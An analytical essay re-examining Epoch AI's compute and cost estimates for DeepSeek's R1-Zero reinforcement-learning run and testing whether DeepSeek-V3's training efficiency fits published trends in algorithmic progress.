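Most of the error probably comes from an ambiguous phrase. *DeepSeekMath* gives a "training batch size" of 1,024 and 64 answers per question, without specifying whether the 1,024 counts questions or answers. Erdil took it to mean questions. The R1 paper counts answers, and if *DeepSeekMath* did too, it used only 16 questions per step. Erdil's formula would then have given about 10²² FLOP.

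The average length of an answer is uncertain because the paper shows it only as a graph. Erdil's 4,000 tokens may be too low for the full run, because answers became much longer after DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, found that the finished R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per answer on its puzzles. This figure is a sensible high assumption, since answers were shorter for most of the training. Longer answers also need more computation for attention, which raises the estimate from 12 FLOP per parameter per token to about 15.

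| Tokens per answer | FLOP per parameter per token | Total FLOP | Utilisation, Erdil's peak | Utilisation, SXM peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8 | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 4,000 | 12 | 9.5 × 10²¹ | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 11,000 | 15 | 3.3 × 10²² | 6.0% | 4.5% |

The first row, which changes only the number of steps and the batch size, gives about a hundredth of the computation Erdil estimated for the run. Even the figure in the last row is about 18 times lower than Erdil's estimate.

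Two large errors mostly cancelled out. On the first row's assumptions, Erdil overestimated the FLOP by a factor of nearly 100 and the utilisation by a factor of 20, which leaves the GPU-hours 4.9 times too high. Correcting only the batch would have made the cost estimate worse, because at 23 per cent utilisation, 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP takes about 5,000 GPU-hours and costs $10,000, a twentieth of what DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero.

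This refutes Erdil's argument that utilisation could not be as low as 5 per cent, and the true figure was probably lower. The conclusion that the run was cheap was still right, because the run needed so little arithmetic that its cost stayed low even with the chips idle most of the time.

### Why the chips were mostly idle

DeepSeek generated answers in rounds of 8,192 and split each round into 16 updates, so the 10,400 steps took 650 rounds. Over 198 hours, that is about 18 minutes per round. Each of the 512 GPUs had on average only 16 answers to work on, and fewer as the short ones finished.

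A round cannot end until its longest answer is finished. At 50 tokens per second, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If every round contained one answer of the maximum length, waiting for those answers would take about 143 of the run's 198 hours. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published the answer lengths or the generation speed. Erdil's generation-speed check was wrong to multiply the number of rounds by the average answer length, because the time depends on the longest answer. The check gave seven to eight days and the run took just over eight, but the agreement is a coincidence, because Erdil assumed twelve times as many rounds as the run had.

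The supplement mentions other delays. After most phases of the loop, the system moves the models out of the GPUs' memory to make room for the next phase, and running test programs on the answers is slow. DeepSeek tried to limit the waiting by scoring answers while the system was still generating others. It also used V3's multi-token prediction to speed up generation, partly to finish the longest answers sooner.

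### The price check and DeepSeek's margin

The price check could not have revealed the error in the batch size, because it started from the same 2 trillion tokens. With 5.3 million answers of 4,000 tokens, the real total was closer to 21 billion. At $1.10 per million, those tokens would cost about $23,000. R1-Zero cost nearly nine times as much, so Erdil was wrong to treat DeepSeek's price as an upper limit. A public service can keep its chips busy with a steady stream of requests, while an RL run has to wait for each round to finish.

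Erdil also believed that DeepSeek was selling access to its models at close to cost. R1 was priced at $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI's o1 at $60, and Erdil attributed the gap mainly to OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's very small ones. In early 2025 DeepSeek published a theoretical profit margin of 545 per cent of cost, or revenue of 6.45 times cost. This assumes that DeepSeek charged R1's full price for all its traffic. Its real profits were much smaller, because it gave much of its service away or sold it at a discount. But discounts do not change the cost of serving a token, and on these figures R1's list price was far above cost.

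If costs are proportional to prices, generating a million output tokens cost DeepSeek about $0.34. V3 has the same architecture as R1, so its discounted price of $0.30 was close to cost, and Erdil's $600,000 for 2 trillion tokens would have been about right for an efficient service. The large margin on R1 therefore had little effect on the price check, which failed because of the number of tokens and the inefficiency of RL.

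### Later use of the estimate

Two later posts in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates series relied on Erdil's estimate. One, on what reasoning models would be able to do, used the $1 million figure to argue that companies could raise their RL budgets by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI contrasted the figure with the tens of millions of dollars that leading companies often spent on pre-training. The real cost strengthens the argument.

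The correction matters more for the other post, on how much further reasoning training could grow. Epoch AI used 6 × 10²³ FLOP there as a possible baseline for o1 because R1 had similar benchmark scores, but warned that o1 might differ in size and training efficiency. It also put R1's RL at about 20 per cent of V3's pre-training compute, but the recalculated share is between 0.2 and 1 per cent.

The post then cited two models with more than 10²³ FLOP of reasoning training, R1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, as evidence that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, which used over 10²⁶ FLOP. R1 is no longer estimated to exceed 10²³ FLOP. The figure for Llama-Nemotron is also doubtful, because it was calculated from 140,000 GPU-hours by assuming 30 per cent utilisation. If Nvidia's run was as inefficient as R1-Zero's, the total could be nearer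 10²² FLOP.

A lower baseline leaves more room for reasoning compute to grow. The post considered a case in which reasoning compute starts near R1's level, grows tenfold every three to five months and catches up with total training compute by 2026. Starting a hundred times lower would delay that by six to ten months. In GPU-hours, which a company pays for, Erdil's error was only about fivefold, so the delay would be two to four months.

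Epoch AI had not added a correction to the post on growth by November 2025, two months after the *Nature* paper was published, or to the other post by June 2026.

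## Whether V3's efficiency fits the trend

Some people doubted DeepSeek's account because V3 seemed too good to have been trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute and did much worse on benchmarks. In the post on R1 for Epoch AI, Erdil attributed the difference to algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's design changes. Erdil also suspected that DeepSeek had better training data, but had less evidence for that. After comparing V3 with the leading American companies' models, Erdil guessed that DeepSeek remained about six months behind those companies in software efficiency, but the post gives no calculation for this estimate.

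A third post for Epoch AI, *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* (2025), compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 matched or outperformed with about a tenth of the compute. The post called this impressive but not "highly unusual", because the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance had been falling by a factor of about 3 each year. But V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1 405B, so the tenfold reduction was much faster than that trend.

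### Where the threefold figure comes from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the trend from about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Erdil was one of the co-authors. For each model they had the size, the amount of training text, the publication date and the perplexity on a standard collection of text. They began with a scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error *L* to its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

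L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. To include progress, Ho and colleagues replaced *N* and *D* with effective amounts that grow with the publication date:

N(effective) = N × e^(a × years),  D(effective) = D × e^(b × years)

A model from 2023 can then perform like a much larger one from 2013. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years. The fitted halving time is 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which Epoch AI rounds to 3.

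Ho and colleagues warn that their method is unreliable over short periods and for individual innovations, and a comparison of V3 with Llama involves both. They also measured how well models predict text, whereas the claims about V3 concern benchmark scores. Their "algorithmic" progress includes improvements in data, because a model may need less data either when the text is better or when it makes better use of the same text.

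### The gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, after training it with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ratio to V3 is

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.3 × 10²⁴ ≈ 11.5

At a factor of 3 a year, five months should reduce the compute by

3^(5/12) ≈ 1.6

V3's 11.5-fold saving equals about 27 months of progress at the trend rate. Even at 6.3-fold a year, the fast end of the confidence interval, five months would bring only a 2.2-fold saving. An 11.5-fold saving in five months is equivalent to about 350-fold a year.

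The gap in GPU-hours is similar. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times V3's 2.788 million. Both runs achieved about 340 trillion FLOP per second on each chip, so DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic did not make its training run faster per chip than Meta's. V3 was cheaper because it needed fewer FLOP to reach the same quality, which is what the trend is supposed to measure.

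One reply is that Llama 3.1 405B was not the most efficient model of its time, because it is dense and other developers were already using mixture of experts. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use an estimate from earlier studies that mixture of experts halves the compute needed. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests a factor of 3 for DeepSeek's more elaborate version. These estimates leave a factor of 4 to 6 unexplained.

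Erdil's six-month lag implies an even larger gap between Llama and its American rivals. If DeepSeek was six months behind in December 2024, the best companies had reached V3's efficiency by about June, a month before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, Meta would then have been more than two years behind them. This may be true, but nobody outside those companies can check it, because they do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1, ten times its figure for R1, but calls the o1 number a speculative guess.

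The smaller Llama 3 70B fits the trend better. Meta released it eight months before V3, and a trend of 3x a year implies a 2.1x saving in compute over eight months, about the actual ratio between the two models. But V3 was a much better model, so the saving at equal quality must have been larger.

A trend is an average, and individual models can be well above or below it. A single outlier is therefore unsurprising, but the average cannot show whether V3 was unusual.

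### Amodei's comparison with Claude

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading closed model, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He wrote that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, 9 to 12 months earlier. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling by a factor of about 4 a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have been 3 to 4 times cheaper. V3 was not as good, and Amodei put the difference at a further factor of about 2. A model 8 times cheaper than Sonnet would therefore have been "on trend".

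If Sonnet cost $30 million, a figure used only for illustration, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3's $5.576 million. This is why Amodei considered DeepSeek on trend at best, and described V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. That gap is similar to Erdil's six months, although Amodei compared the models' capabilities and Erdil compared how efficiently the companies trained them.

The result depends heavily on the factor of 2, which is Amodei's judgement. Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO*, a commentary on the essay, objects that the version of Sonnet that beat V3 at coding came out later than the one whose date Amodei used. Without the factor of 2, the expected saving is a factor of 3 to 4, and V3 would be somewhat ahead of the trend. Amodei also did not explain how he derived the figure of 4 a year, and he had an interest in the answer because he headed a competitor and supported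 export controls on chips to China.

Byrnes thinks the figure involves double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilisation drops from 60 to 40 per cent because the larger cluster is harder to run. If its engineers bring utilisation back to 60 per cent, they may count this as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, although the company has only restored its old efficiency on more hardware.

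Even so, Amodei's comparison is more useful than the one with Llama, because Sonnet was among the best models of its time and the cost estimate comes from its developer. On either version, V3 is within a factor of about 2 of the trend, whereas the Llama comparison puts it a factor of 7 away. This is stronger evidence that Llama 3.1 405B was unusually inefficient than that V3 was unusually efficient.

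### Newer estimates of the trend

Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 paper, gave a new estimate in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 post for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. This includes post-training, which the older figure left out. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and accepted a critic's point that the 2024 method wrongly treats all companies as equally good at any given time. Correcting this could change the estimate by almost an order of magnitude.

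*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) used a more direct method. For each level of an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly reduction in compute. The median reduction across levels was a factor of 16, and a weighted average was nearly 60, with individual results ranging from 2 to about 30,000. Scher's overall estimate was 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

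Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had made up for poor efficiency with a great deal of compute, and that they were driving Scher's results. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold per year and the average fell only to 44-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. But at the one level where Llama 3.1 405B was the starting point, Scher had found a 210-fold saving per year, 13 times the median. Shah's suggestion of separate figures for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini therefore still makes sense for V3.

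Two other works argue that the older figure is misleadingly high. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations from 2012 to 2023. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. The large exception was the change to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. The transformer's advantage kept growing with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

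The other growing gain came from a correction to the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and attributed 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. Much of what looked like a steady flow of new methods may therefore have been companies using the same two methods at larger and larger scale.

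This makes the gap between V3 and Llama harder to explain. Both are transformers trained after the correction to the scaling rule, so neither of the two large gains accounts for the difference. V3 also used less compute, so any method that works better at scale should have helped it less. In the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of mixture of experts over a dense transformer stays at a factor of 2 over time.

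However, their study stops in 2023 and does not cover multi-head latent attention or DeepSeek's way of balancing experts. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Anson Ho found the argument persuasive but pointed out that it extrapolates from small experiments over about five orders of magnitude.

Byrnes, drawing partly on this study, roughly estimated that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the corrected scaling rule, total less than tenfold, or around 30 per cent a year. Byrnes counted data, methods for handling long texts and hardware-specific engineering separately. Byrnes disclaims expertise in the subject, and raised the estimate from an initial range of three- to fivefold after readers listed methods in V3 and other recent models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested.

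The table applies the main estimates to the gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Estimate | Factor per year | Expected saving in 5 months | Time needed for a saving of 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.4 | 39 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.6 | 27 months |
| Amodei | 4 | 1.8 | 21 months |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | 10 | 2.6 | 13 months |
| Scher, median | 16 | 3.2 | 11 months |
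| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 5.5 | 7 months |

None of these estimates gives a factor of 11.5 in five months. V3 looks much less exceptional under the higher estimates than under a factor of 3, but the higher estimates became available later, and Epoch AI's post relied on the factor of 3.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher distinguishes two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly developers learn to reach an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the goal is possible, can read what others have published, and can train on the output of existing models.

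V3 is mainly evidence about catch-up, since it reached a level that other companies had already reached. It doesn't show what DeepSeek's methods would have achieved with ten times the compute, which is what matters for the frontier. According to the Epoch AI post on spending, multi-head latent attention, the new load balancing and shared experts should improve even the largest models. Josephson likewise wrote that V3's most important methods work best at scale. But Josephson's own experiments used a model of about 165 million parameters and tested neither multi-head latent attention nor mixture of experts, so the claim about V3 comes from reading the literature.

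The distinction also affects which trend V3 should be compared with. The factor of 3 comes from a statistical fit to models of every quality, while Scher's factor of 16 to 60 comes only from models that set a new record for low compute. V3 set such a record, so Scher's method is the closer match. It is also noisier, because a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to be counted as a record.

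### Better data as an explanation

Better training data could explain much of the gap without any change to the model. Anson Ho argued this by comparing V3 with GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Yet both are transformers, and Ho could not see how mixture of experts and new forms of attention would account for that much improvement. Ho concluded that the improvement probably came mostly from data, and partly from some gains growing at larger scale.

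Ho credits the argument about data to Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter them heavily, add text written by other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, can save a great deal of compute. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, as such estimates usually do.

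In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data directly by training small models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together the improvements came to a factor of only 1.57 a year. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to also learn from worse text, and that many recipe improvements help only at larger scale. V3's training used over 300,000 times as much compute as their largest runs, so the ratio of 12 to 3.7 may not apply to it.

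According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek accepts that V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. It also says that the data included a large amount of mathematics and code, which would help on the benchmarks where V3 did well.

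How much the OpenAI answers helped V3 is unknown. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that deliberate distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold. A reduction that large would account for most of the gap that remains between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B after allowing for mixture of experts. But answers on crawled pages probably help much less than examples chosen for training. Meta also trained on web text, so its data probably contained some of the same material, and only the difference between the two companies' data could favour V3. Neither company has released its training data, so outsiders cannot test how much of V3's efficiency came from DeepSeek's methods and how much from its data.

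### Efficiency and spending on compute

The Epoch AI post used V3 to argue that greater efficiency would raise spending on compute. That argument does not depend on whether V3 was exactly on trend. Better methods make large training runs more worthwhile, and people find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper, especially if it can replace human labour. Spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. The post predicted that spending would keep rising with efficiency unless new uses for AI stopped appearing, in which case greater efficiency would reduce spending.
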